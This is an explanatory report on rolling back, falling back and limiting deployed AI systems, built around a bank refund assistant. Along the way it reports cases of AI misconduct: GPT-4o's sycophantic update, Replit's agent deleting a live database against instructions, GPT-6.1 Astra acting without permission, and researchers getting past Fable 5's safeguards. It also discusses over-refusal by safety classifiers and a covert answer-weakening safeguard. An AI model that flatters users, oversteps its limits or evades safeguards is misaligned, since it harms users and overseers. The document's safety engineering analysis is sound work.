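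The bank has to prepare before anything goes wrong by keeping the old bundle ready to run. As well as its saved files, the old version needs server capacity, working credentials for its tools and a model that is still available. A bank that rents its model from a supplier usually can't keep a copy of the weights, so its contract should state how long the supplier will keep the old model available. *Software Update Management System Operations*, a set of engineering notes on self-driving vehicles, recommends keeping earlier releases available for a defined rollback window.

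After the halt, the bank checks the old bundle against its current data and interfaces. Suppose the payment system accepted amounts in cents until September and now accepts them in euros. For a €40 refund, the old assistant sends "4000", just as it did when it passed its tests, and the payment system pays out €4,000.

The documents are harder to deal with. If the bank restores August's documents, the assistant will quote August's fees, but giving the old assistant today's documents creates a bundle that nobody has tested. Today's documents are usually the better choice, because the old fees are certainly wrong and the assistant will probably read the new ones correctly. The bank could remove most of the doubt by testing this kind of change in advance, much as a device manufacturer does under an FDA plan. The certificate could then cover any fee table in the same format.

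The bank can also replay past requests on the old version, with the payment tool disconnected, and compare the answers with what should have happened. At 25 refunds an hour, one week provides 4,200 to replay. The replay should include the requests that led to the halt. If the old version makes the same mistakes, the bank learns in about an hour that this rollback won't help.

Many operators then redirect traffic gradually, starting with a small share. This catches obvious failures, such as an expired password, but it is a slow way to find rare ones. Suppose the old version now gets one refund in 50 wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, the bank must watch *n* refunds, where

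1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95

so *n* is 149. If 5% of traffic goes to the old version, it handles 1.25 refunds an hour, and 149 refunds take about five days. The replay would contain about 84 such mistakes.

Once all the traffic has moved, the bank has to confirm that every running copy is the intended version, because one forgotten server can keep running the faulty version while everyone believes it is gone. In the vehicle notes, a release is finished only when all targeted vehicles report the expected version and staff have accounted for the rest.

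The newer version will also have written records that the older one now has to use.

| What the newer version left | What the bank should do with it |
|---|---|
| Payments and account freezes | Keep them, along with unconfirmed instructions and their keys |
| A new kind of entry, such as "partly refunded" | Convert it to a form that the older version can read, or send the case to a reviewer |
| Details from customers, such as a new address | Keep them once staff have confirmed where they came from |
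| Notes that the assistant wrote for its own later use | Set them aside until someone has checked them |

An assistant that doesn't recognise "partly refunded" might treat the refund as unpaid and issue it again. If someone tampered with the newer version, its notes may also contain planted instructions, which the older version could follow too. Restoring the whole memory from August would remove those instructions, but also every change of address since then. The bank can separate the planted instructions from the real updates much more easily if each entry shows which version wrote it.

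None of this reverses the decisions that the newer version has already made about customers, which the bank has to find and review separately.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

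OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

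The quick prompt change was sensible because it reached users at least a day before the old model did. But it created a third bundle, the new model with an emergency prompt, which OpenAI could hardly have tested for long. An operator that uses such a patch has to remove it during the rollback, or the old model will run with instructions written for the new one.

The fault came from a combination of changes. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This early assessment, published within a week of the rollback, does not measure how much each change contributed.

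OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. However, a test that counts thumbs-up ratings is poorly suited to detecting flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it chose the positive figures over the testers' impressions. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release, even when the figures look good.

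The missing test also affects what "certified" meant for the version that OpenAI restored, because that version had gone through a release process with the same gap. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The best evidence for the old version was that very many people had already used it without a comparable problem. That was a good reason to restore it quickly, but it doesn't replace a test. A company that rolls back because of a newly discovered fault should test the old version for that fault as soon as it has a way to.

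OpenAI could also go back easily because it owned both versions and the previous one had been running only days earlier. An operator that relies on somebody else's model has fewer options.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a US export-control order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. These included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

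American customers lost access too, although the order didn't bar them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. These could let more users keep access during a future halt, but they would require companies to collect sensitive information about people whom a halt may never affect.

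All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A company that had switched to Fable 5 on release day had used its previous set-up only three days earlier, so it could probably go back without much trouble, but one that had built a new product around Fable 5 had no earlier version to restore. Mythos 5 would have been a poor backup even without the order, because it and Fable 5 share the same underlying model.

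Moving customers to other models may not have reduced the risk behind the order. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, customers who fell back to Opus 4.8 still had access to the ability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have little to check Anthropic's account against.

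The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, and some subscriptions at first included Fable 5 for only up to half of the weekly usage limit.

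Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an added classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days about tighter limits on programming tasks and blocked questions on basic biology. A customer that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore needed to test it again in July, even though the name was the same.

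The suspension also showed that developers and governments had no agreed rule for when a weakness justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that a narrow way around the safeguards shouldn't be enough, and that withdrawing models on that basis would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are now drafting a scale for rating such weaknesses. Its criteria are how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

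Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe cases as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It doesn't specify when it would withdraw a model completely or which model would replace it. Commitments on both points would be more useful to customers than the severity scale, because customers could test the replacement in advance.

### Failed updates in vehicles

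Zastrow (2021), who works for the carmaker Stellantis, lists the ability to restore the previous version after a failed update among UN Regulation No. 156's requirements for wireless vehicle updates. Sibros (2021), a company that sells vehicle update software, says manufacturers should use a safe state instead when a rollback is impossible or undesirable.

The UN defines a safe state as an operating mode that, after a failure, is "without an unreasonable level of risk". This is more specific than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but the manufacturer still has to decide what counts as unreasonable. Sibros mentions a badly timed update that left a driver stranded for hours on a busy motorway.

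The regulation therefore also requires the vehicle to have enough power to finish an update before the update starts. If an update could be unsafe while someone is driving, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the vehicle until the update ends.

Manufacturers must also be able to identify every software version and the relevant hardware, check that the software on a component matches the approved version, and find out which other systems an update affects. An identification number links the software to the vehicle's legal approval. UL, a testing and certification company, says this number should be unique for each software version in each vehicle type. With similar records, the bank would have known that its payment system no longer accepted cents.

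The rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly produced vehicles since July 2024, according to the software company itemis. They only partly solve the problem, because they require restoring the old version when an update fails or is interrupted, and an update can install correctly and still make a car brake too late. OpenAI's April update also installed correctly, despite its faults.

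Going back to an earlier version can also raise doubts about approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects a vehicle's approval, for example because earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle. Reinstalling old software on a car with a new braking component could raise the same doubt, even though the software was once approved.

### When the old version is the wrong choice

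Sometimes the old version has the same fault as the new one. If the bank's assistant pays false claims because of an error in the payment tool, and both versions use that tool, a rollback won't stop the false payments. The bank may not notice for a while, particularly if the fault is rare, and may then waste time looking for a cause elsewhere.

An old version can also have security holes that the newer one closed. These may be more dangerous than before the update, because attackers can learn about them from the announcement of the fix. If Anthropic went back to the June version of Fable 5, it would lose the classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report. An operator could restore the old model and keep the new filter, but that is another untested bundle and needs at least a quick replay.

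The certified version may no longer be available, because suppliers retire models. A bank that has saved the prompt, tools, documents, filters and settings still can't restore that version without the original model. A substitute model from the same supplier would make it a new system, even if the supplier recommends the substitute. The bank should test its rollback target again whenever the supplier announces a retirement date, and choose another before that date passes.

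A certificate can also go out of date without any change to the software. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that analyses pictures of skin lesions, which its manufacturer validated with one camera. Suppose a later update adds support for a second camera, and a clinic buys that camera. If the manufacturer then rolls the program back, the clinic will be using the new camera with software that nobody tested on it. The results may look normal, so the problem is harder to notice than a program that refuses to start.

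The collapse of a trading system at Knight Capital in 2012 is a much older case and involved no AI, but it shows how badly old code can behave in new conditions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was a large American stockbroker whose system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

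Knight had stopped using one function of this system, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012 it installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, or order marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

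On 1 August, orders with the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The system made over four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Removing the new code makes matters worse in Knight's situation, though it seems the obvious response when trouble starts just after a release. The seven working servers work because they have the new code. The previous version was harmless only as long as nobody sent it the flag that starts Power Peg, and customers' orders still carry that flag. If an engineer puts the previous version back on those seven servers, Power Peg will return on them and all eight servers will be faulty instead of one.

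Knight could have copied the new code to the eighth server or stopped accepting orders with the flag, but its staff first had to discover that one server was different. They had a chance to do so before the market opened at 9:30, because from about 8:01 an internal system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. It also had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, so the orders continued while the technicians looked for the cause.

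The bank should therefore stop the faulty function before changing any versions. Its staff can then check which version each server is running and whether the faulty servers differ from the healthy ones. If only one server is faulty and it is running the old version, the bank should finish the update.

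## Switching to a simpler or less capable system

A rollback changes the system for every customer and takes at least a few minutes. Some services can also switch automatically to a simpler or less capable system while running, sometimes for a single request. In a model fallback, a weaker model may answer a request that a safety check has blocked. Engineers of aircraft and other machines use a related method, in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one before an accident.

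The reasons for trusting a less capable replacement differ from the reasons for trusting a simpler one. A less capable model is less useful to somebody planning a cyberattack, but it isn't necessarily more reliable. Engineers trust a simple controller because they have been able to verify it.

### How a blocked request reaches another model

Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that check every request for signs of dangerous work, such as writing malware. Suppose the bank's security team uses the API, which connects a customer's own software to the model, to ask how an attacker could exploit a flaw in the bank's login page. The classifier blocks the request because it can't distinguish the team from an attacker.

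According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a refusal with the web status code 200, which means success. One field gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, and another gives the category, in this case "cyber". A bank that watches only its error rate will miss every refusal. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and substitute answers separately, with an alert if the two numbers diverge.

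If the bank has set up a fallback, the API then runs the same request on another model. The bank can accept the model Anthropic recommends for that category, or name up to three from a permitted list for the API to try in order. The response identifies the model that answered and marks where the switch happened. If every model declines, the bank gets the last refusal.

For about an hour, later messages in the conversation go straight to the substitute. This avoids paying for another attempt that Fable 5 would predictably decline. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so the conversation may switch back to Fable 5.

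Anthropic's recommendations can change, so a bank that accepts them may run an untested bundle. The substitute also receives the same tools as Fable 5, including the one that pays refunds. For anything that moves money, the bank should name a model it has already tested for that purpose.

The classifier can also stop an answer partway through. If there is no fallback model, the bank should discard the partial answer. If there is one and the bank streams answers, showing the text as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen. If the bank doesn't stream answers, the fallback model starts again and the bank never receives the partial answer.

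A substitute that continues a stream receives the earlier text but not the earlier tool requests. Suppose Fable 5 writes "I'll refund your €40 now" and requests the refund, and the classifier then stops the answer. If the bank's software started the refund as soon as the request appeared, the substitute has no record of it and may request it again. The software should wait for the complete response before using a tool, or give both requests the same idempotency key.

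One category of blocked request, asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, has no recommended substitute system. Anthropic blocks these requests because competitors could use the reasoning to train a copy of the model, a practice called distillation. But innocent instructions often trigger the block, such as a system prompt telling the model to write out its reasoning before each answer. A bank with that instruction in its prompt could see many ordinary requests refused, and would have to change the prompt.

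### Automatic in the apps, optional in the API

In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, blocked biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same routing for a later version.

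Users who would rather not switch can turn the feature off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model by hand.

API customers get only the refusal until they configure a fallback. The difference is reasonable, because a person can read a notice and judge the new answer, while a company's software may depend on how a particular model behaves. But it leaves a lot to the developer. For example, if the bank's assistant passes part of a task to other agents, those agents' requests need their own fallback settings.

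The substitute may also have classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 itself falls back to Opus 5 for requests about sensitive biology and to Opus 4.8 for requests about cyberattack techniques. If Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, the user has to rewrite it.

Fable 5 originally had a less transparent safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models. According to a passage from Anthropic in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings.

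Anthropic soon replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it. It said an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags). Anthropic now calls its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

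The reversal was right, because someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may waste days looking for a mistake in their own work. Unmarked changes also spoil tests of the model. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the British government's software for testing AI models, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a real failure. The software therefore records which model produced each answer.

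### When the substitute is overloaded

The API returns the refusal without trying the substitute if the substitute is overloaded or the customer has reached the substitute's rate limit (the most requests the customer may send it in a given time). Anthropic advises customers to set this limit according to the number of refusals they expect, "or fallbacks degrade to refusals under load".

That number can change suddenly. Suppose the classifiers normally block five of the bank's 100 conversations an hour, each at the first of four messages. The substitute answers the blocked message and the three that follow, so it handles 20 messages an hour, and a limit of 50 seems ample.

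One morning, an employee adds a technical description of some new malware to the documents the assistant looks up. The classifiers check what the model reads as well as what the customer types, so the new page could set them off in every conversation that uses it. If this happens in 60 conversations an hour, the substitute needs to handle 240 messages an hour, nearly five times its limit. As in the San Francisco blackout, many cases need help at once for the same reason.

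The bank can reduce the risk by testing new documents with the model before adding them. It should also decide what customers will see if both models are unavailable, so that someone asking about transfer fees doesn't get an unexplained refusal.

Only a classifier's refusal triggers this kind of fallback, so it doesn't protect against an outage. If Fable 5 is overloaded or has a server error, the customer gets the error. A customer needs separate arrangements for a suspension like the one in June 2026.

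### From rerouting to waiting at OpenAI

OpenAI began rerouting requests in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how repeated flags could send all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user joined a programme for verified security work or the restriction ended. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. This is fairer to users whose later requests are harmless, but it can miss a pattern spread across several requests.

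When the rerouting began, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program displayed the notices. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion from 12 February, a user reported that the model had become much slower that afternoon and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 answering. The rerouting happened again later, even though the user had verified their identity. A single report doesn't show how common this was, but few users would have thought to check a log.

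OpenAI changed the procedure with GPT-5.6. A flagged request now waits for a further automated check, after which the answer either continues or is withheld. Meanwhile, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that this procedure won't switch models without telling the user.

API customers may instead receive an error and temporarily lose access to a model that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period, which customers can ask to shorten if they think the restriction is a mistake. If a company doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, the whole company can lose access, so one customer's suspicious messages could stop the bank's assistant for everybody. With identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only that customer, after a human review and warnings.

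GPT-6 Astra adds a monitor for actions that the model may not be authorised to take. If the monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT or Codex users may be able to review the action, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can happen to legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

| Service | What follows a flag | What the user can do |
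|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | A weaker model usually answers, with a notice | Turn switching off, or change back later |
| Claude API | The request ends in a refusal | Set up a fallback in advance |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 answers | Verify their identity |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | The answer waits for another check | Wait, or retry with Luna |
| OpenAI API, models rated High or Critical | An error, and sometimes a temporary loss of access | Appeal |

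Switching to a less capable system keeps work moving but produces weaker answers. Waiting avoids this, but can leave an unattended task half finished. A bank could reasonably let a weaker model explain transfer fees, but it should stop a flagged refund before payment and send it to a reviewer.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The figure doesn't show how many of the flagged sessions were harmless. If one session in 1,000 were dangerous, and the safeguards flagged it along with 39 harmless ones, they would trigger in 4% of sessions and 39 of every 40 flags would be wrong.

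Anthropic deliberately accepts many such mistakes. It lets a request through only if the request looks very clearly safe, and it calls the probably harmless requests that it also blocks a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than at any previous launch, reasoning that this would let people use the model for everything else.

In biology, Anthropic went further and at first blocked almost every question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of why harmful and beneficial work are hard to separate. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a toxic component of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

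In August 2026, a new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. But requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so the change may make little difference to professional biologists and drug developers, who Anthropic acknowledges can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

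Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. Part of the improvement comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though it may not develop ways to exploit them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at applying the same rule.

Anthropic's pricing also suggests that mistaken refusals are more common in cybersecurity than in biology, language-model development or reasoning extraction. The company charges for refusals that come before any output in those three categories, where it measures few false positives, but not in cybersecurity.

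Anecdotal evidence from security workers supports this. Some complained that Fable 5's safeguards hindered even innocuous tasks, according to Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, told the publication that when he tested Fable 5 on authorised, multi-step attack work, it handed every turn to Opus 4.8. He regarded this as the safeguard working as Anthropic had announced. It also meant that he got no benefit from the stronger model.

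OpenAI has had similar complaints. Vaughan found dozens of reports of false positives on the public page where users report problems with Codex, and a user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of locking people out through "false triggers". People who have no trouble rarely write such reports, so the number of reports doesn't show how often false positives occur. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it.

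Both companies therefore offer wider access to people whose identity and work they have checked. This addresses the problem more directly than a finer classifier would, because a defender and an attacker can write identical requests. It helps students and volunteers less if they have no organisation to vouch for them.

More careful checking can also reduce fallbacks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage check for Opus 5, in which a quick probe examines the model's internal activity on every request and sends suspicious ones to a second stage. Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity, though it is also less capable and has less strict safeguards.

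The harm from a false positive depends on the substitute. If Opus 4.8 answers a harmless question nearly as well as Fable 5 would, a wide safety margin does little harm. The same margin does much more harm to a virologist whose question needs the stronger model, or to a customer whose fallback has reached its rate limit.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

Engineers often can't prove a complex program correct. The Simplex architecture therefore runs a complex controller until a monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that using several different programs makes a system robust, and proposed this design as an alternative.

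*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle using the example of sorting a list. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They allow the fast program to reorder the list but not to add, remove or change items. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is always correct, however badly the fast program performs.

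A flight computer's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to know whether a movement of the rudder is the right one. The monitor checks only whether a command would keep the aircraft within the limits from which the simple controller can steady it. It allows any command that does, even if a better one exists, and rejects the rest.

The Boeing 777 uses this idea. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller is based on the control rules of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by 2008. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

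Sha names three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch, the simple part runs in time, and the simple part works correctly despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, treats Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

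Much of the later work, known as runtime assurance, concerns when to switch. The recoverable region is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe, and the monitor has to hand over control before the system leaves it. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues find this region using a mathematical proof that the system can't cross from it into danger while the simple controller is in charge.

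Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, use a verified switching rule as well as a verified safety controller. Both are needed because even a perfect safety controller cannot help if the system switches to it too late. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, extend Simplex with checks that run while the system operates.

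### When the car has to start braking

The example of a car shows how engineers can calculate a recoverable region. Suppose complex software is driving the car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can only brake. It takes effect after 0.5 seconds and then slows the car by 5 m/s every second.

During the delay, the car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres. While braking, it travels 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The monitor must therefore switch at least 50 metres before the obstacle. In general, with speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the distance *d* to the obstacle must satisfy

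d ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

Every combination of speed and distance that satisfies this condition lies in the recoverable region. If the monitor switches to the simple controller only when the obstacle is 45 metres away, the car still hits it at about 25 km/h, even though the controller brakes as designed.

The calculation depends on the road and on the monitor itself.

| Conditions | Latest point for the switch |
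|---|---|
| 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| 20 m/s on a slippery road, braking at 3 m/s² | 77 m |
| 30 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | 105 m |
| 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², with a check every 0.1 s and distance readings up to 3 m too high | 55 m |

In the last row, the car can travel two metres between checks, and the obstacle may be three metres closer than it appears. Engineers add both to the 50 metres. They could make the car switch even earlier to be safe, but then it would brake for parked vehicles that its normal software was about to steer around. Anthropic makes the same trade-off with its safety margin, except that the engineers can calculate the minimum.

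The formula also assumes that stopping is safe. On a level crossing, the simple controller would need to drive the car off the tracks before stopping, so its recoverable region would have a different shape.

### Why language tasks have no known braking distance

Nobody has established a comparable boundary for open-ended language tasks. A few numbers are enough to predict where the car will stop. When an assistant advises a customer on a mortgage, the relevant facts include the conversation, the customer's finances and what she does after reading the advice, and no known equation can predict from them when harm becomes unavoidable.

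Language tasks also have no single safe action equivalent to braking, since even a refusal can harm someone, such as a customer whose card has been stolen. And a weaker language model is not a verified controller. Opus 4.8, for example, is older and less capable than Fable 5 but still far too complex for anyone to prove its answers will be correct.

Model fallback doesn't reliably meet Sha's other conditions either. The substitute may receive the same conversation, including any false or planted information that misled the first model. Rate limits can prevent it from answering in time. When a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the user may have read the harmful part before the switch.

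Astra's monitor resembles the Simplex switch in that it checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI has not shown that the monitor will always stop a task early enough, and describes it as a second layer that can't replace a well-behaved model.

The review-queue limits in SARC and in Wang and Rachev come closer to a calculated boundary. To apply them, an operator has to know how long an action stays reversible or how unreliable the system currently is, and the operator may not know either for an open-ended task.

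The method is more practical for a narrow function with a clear limit. The bank could treat refunds much like Sha's sorting problem. The assistant proposes a refund, and a short program checks that the amount doesn't exceed the price of the order, that the money is going back to the original card, and that nobody has refunded the order before. If a proposal fails the check or takes too long, the program doesn't make the payment and opens a case for a reviewer. The check prevents a €4,000 refund on a €40 order, whatever the assistant writes, but it can't establish whether the customer returned the goods.

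The bank can also calculate when the monitor must stop new refunds to limit total losses. Suppose the bank will accept at most €5,000 a day in refunds that no person has reviewed. The earlier cap allows up to €1,000 in unconfirmed refunds, which may still be paid after the monitor stops new ones, so the monitor has to act when confirmed payments reach €4,000. The bank can't do this for wrong answers about mortgages because it has no running total of them.

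## Keeping the system running in read-only mode

If a bank distrusts what its assistant does with customers' money but has no reason to doubt its answers, it can switch the assistant to read-only mode, in which it keeps running but cannot act. Customers still get quick answers to their 70 questions an hour, and the four reviewers take over the refunds and freezes.

### Telling the assistant not to act

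The quickest way to restrict the assistant is to add an instruction to the system prompt not to make any changes. The assistant will usually comply, but the payment system still accepts its requests, so if it issues a refund anyway, the refund will go through.

Replit, a company whose AI agent builds software for its customers, had a well-known failure of this kind. In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. According to SFist (2025), the agent acknowledged ignoring clear instructions to show all proposed changes first. It also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

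Newer models can have the same weakness. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model would go ahead with a task without asking permission. It also sometimes used external tools when that might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model did worse in this respect than its predecessor, so a bank can't assume that each new version will respect limits better than the last.

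The bank should still tell the assistant about the restriction. Otherwise the assistant may promise a customer a refund that it can't make, or keep trying a tool that no longer works.

### Removing the power to act

Changing the assistant's credentials is more reliable. Suppose the assistant has one key that lets it view and make payments. The bank creates a second key that the payment system accepts only for viewing, gives it to the assistant and revokes the first. The payment system then rejects every new refund instruction, whatever the model writes. The bank needs to create the second key in advance, because revoking the only key would also stop the assistant from answering questions about payments. The bank should also check that the new key can't be used to create other keys.

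The program that connects the model to its tools can also reject every request for the refund tool. Deleting the tool's description from the prompt isn't enough, since the model may have seen it earlier in the conversation and may still request the tool. The bank should block general-purpose tools too, such as one that runs code, because nobody can list everything those tools can do.

The bank can also restrict the assistant's network access by listing the addresses its server may contact and blocking all others. This can stop actions that nobody thought of when choosing which tools to block. But the filter can't separate actions that share an address, so if the payment system uses one address for both lookups and payments, the bank has to allow both or block both.

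Several barriers protect the bank better than one, provided they don't share a weakness. If the settings for all three are in one file, a single typing error could remove them all. The bank can check the payment barrier by using the assistant's new key to try to refund one cent to a test account.

Replit changed what its agent could reach. Its apps had used one database for development and live customer data, according to HackerNoon, and the company began separating the two within days. With separate databases, an agent can keep its full powers over a test copy, where a mistake does little harm. Masad said the separation would prevent this kind of deletion "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. This holds only while the agent has no credentials for the live database, and somebody still has to check its changes before they go live.

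Masad also said Replit was working on a planning or chat-only mode, in which customers could discuss changes without risking their software, according to Fortune (2025). Such a mode would suit a code freeze better than an instruction, as long as Replit also removed the agent's ability to make changes.

### Degrees between acting and stopping

The bank can choose how much power to remove. Of the 70 questions an hour in the table, 40 are general, such as those about fees, and 30 are about the customer's own account.

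| Degree | What happens to a €40 refund request | Requests per hour reaching reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The assistant usually pays it | 5 |
| Act after approval | The assistant prepares the payment, and a reviewer's approval releases it | 30 |
| Draft only | The assistant writes a proposal, and a reviewer makes the payment | 30 |
| Look up only | The assistant reports the status of the order, and a reviewer does the rest | 30 |
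| Answer from fixed text | The assistant shows a paragraph about refunds that staff wrote, and a reviewer does the rest | 60 |

In read-only mode, the system can draft a payment, but the reviewer has to enter it. This takes longer than clicking to approve, but it gives the reviewer another chance to notice a wrong amount. A system that makes the payment itself once a reviewer approves it is not in read-only mode. Reviewers can approve out of habit, as Anthropic found when most of its testers approved a dangerous command.

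An assistant that answers from fixed text can show the wrong paragraph, but it can't invent a fee. It also needs no access to customers' accounts, which makes it the safest choice after tampering. But it can't answer the 30 account questions, so reviewers receive 60 requests an hour and can finish only 40, and the backlog grows by 20 an hour.

The bank can restrict each function to a different degree. It might let the assistant look up payments and draft refunds, but limit its answers to mortgage questions to fixed text.

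### The reviewers' queue at 75% utilisation

If the assistant still answers all 70 questions, the reviewers are busy 75% of the time. In the Erlang C formula, *a* is then 3, X is 13.5 and Y is 13, so the probability that a case has to wait is 13.5/26.5, or 0.51. Dividing this by the spare capacity of 10 cases an hour gives a mean wait of 0.051 hours, or about three minutes.

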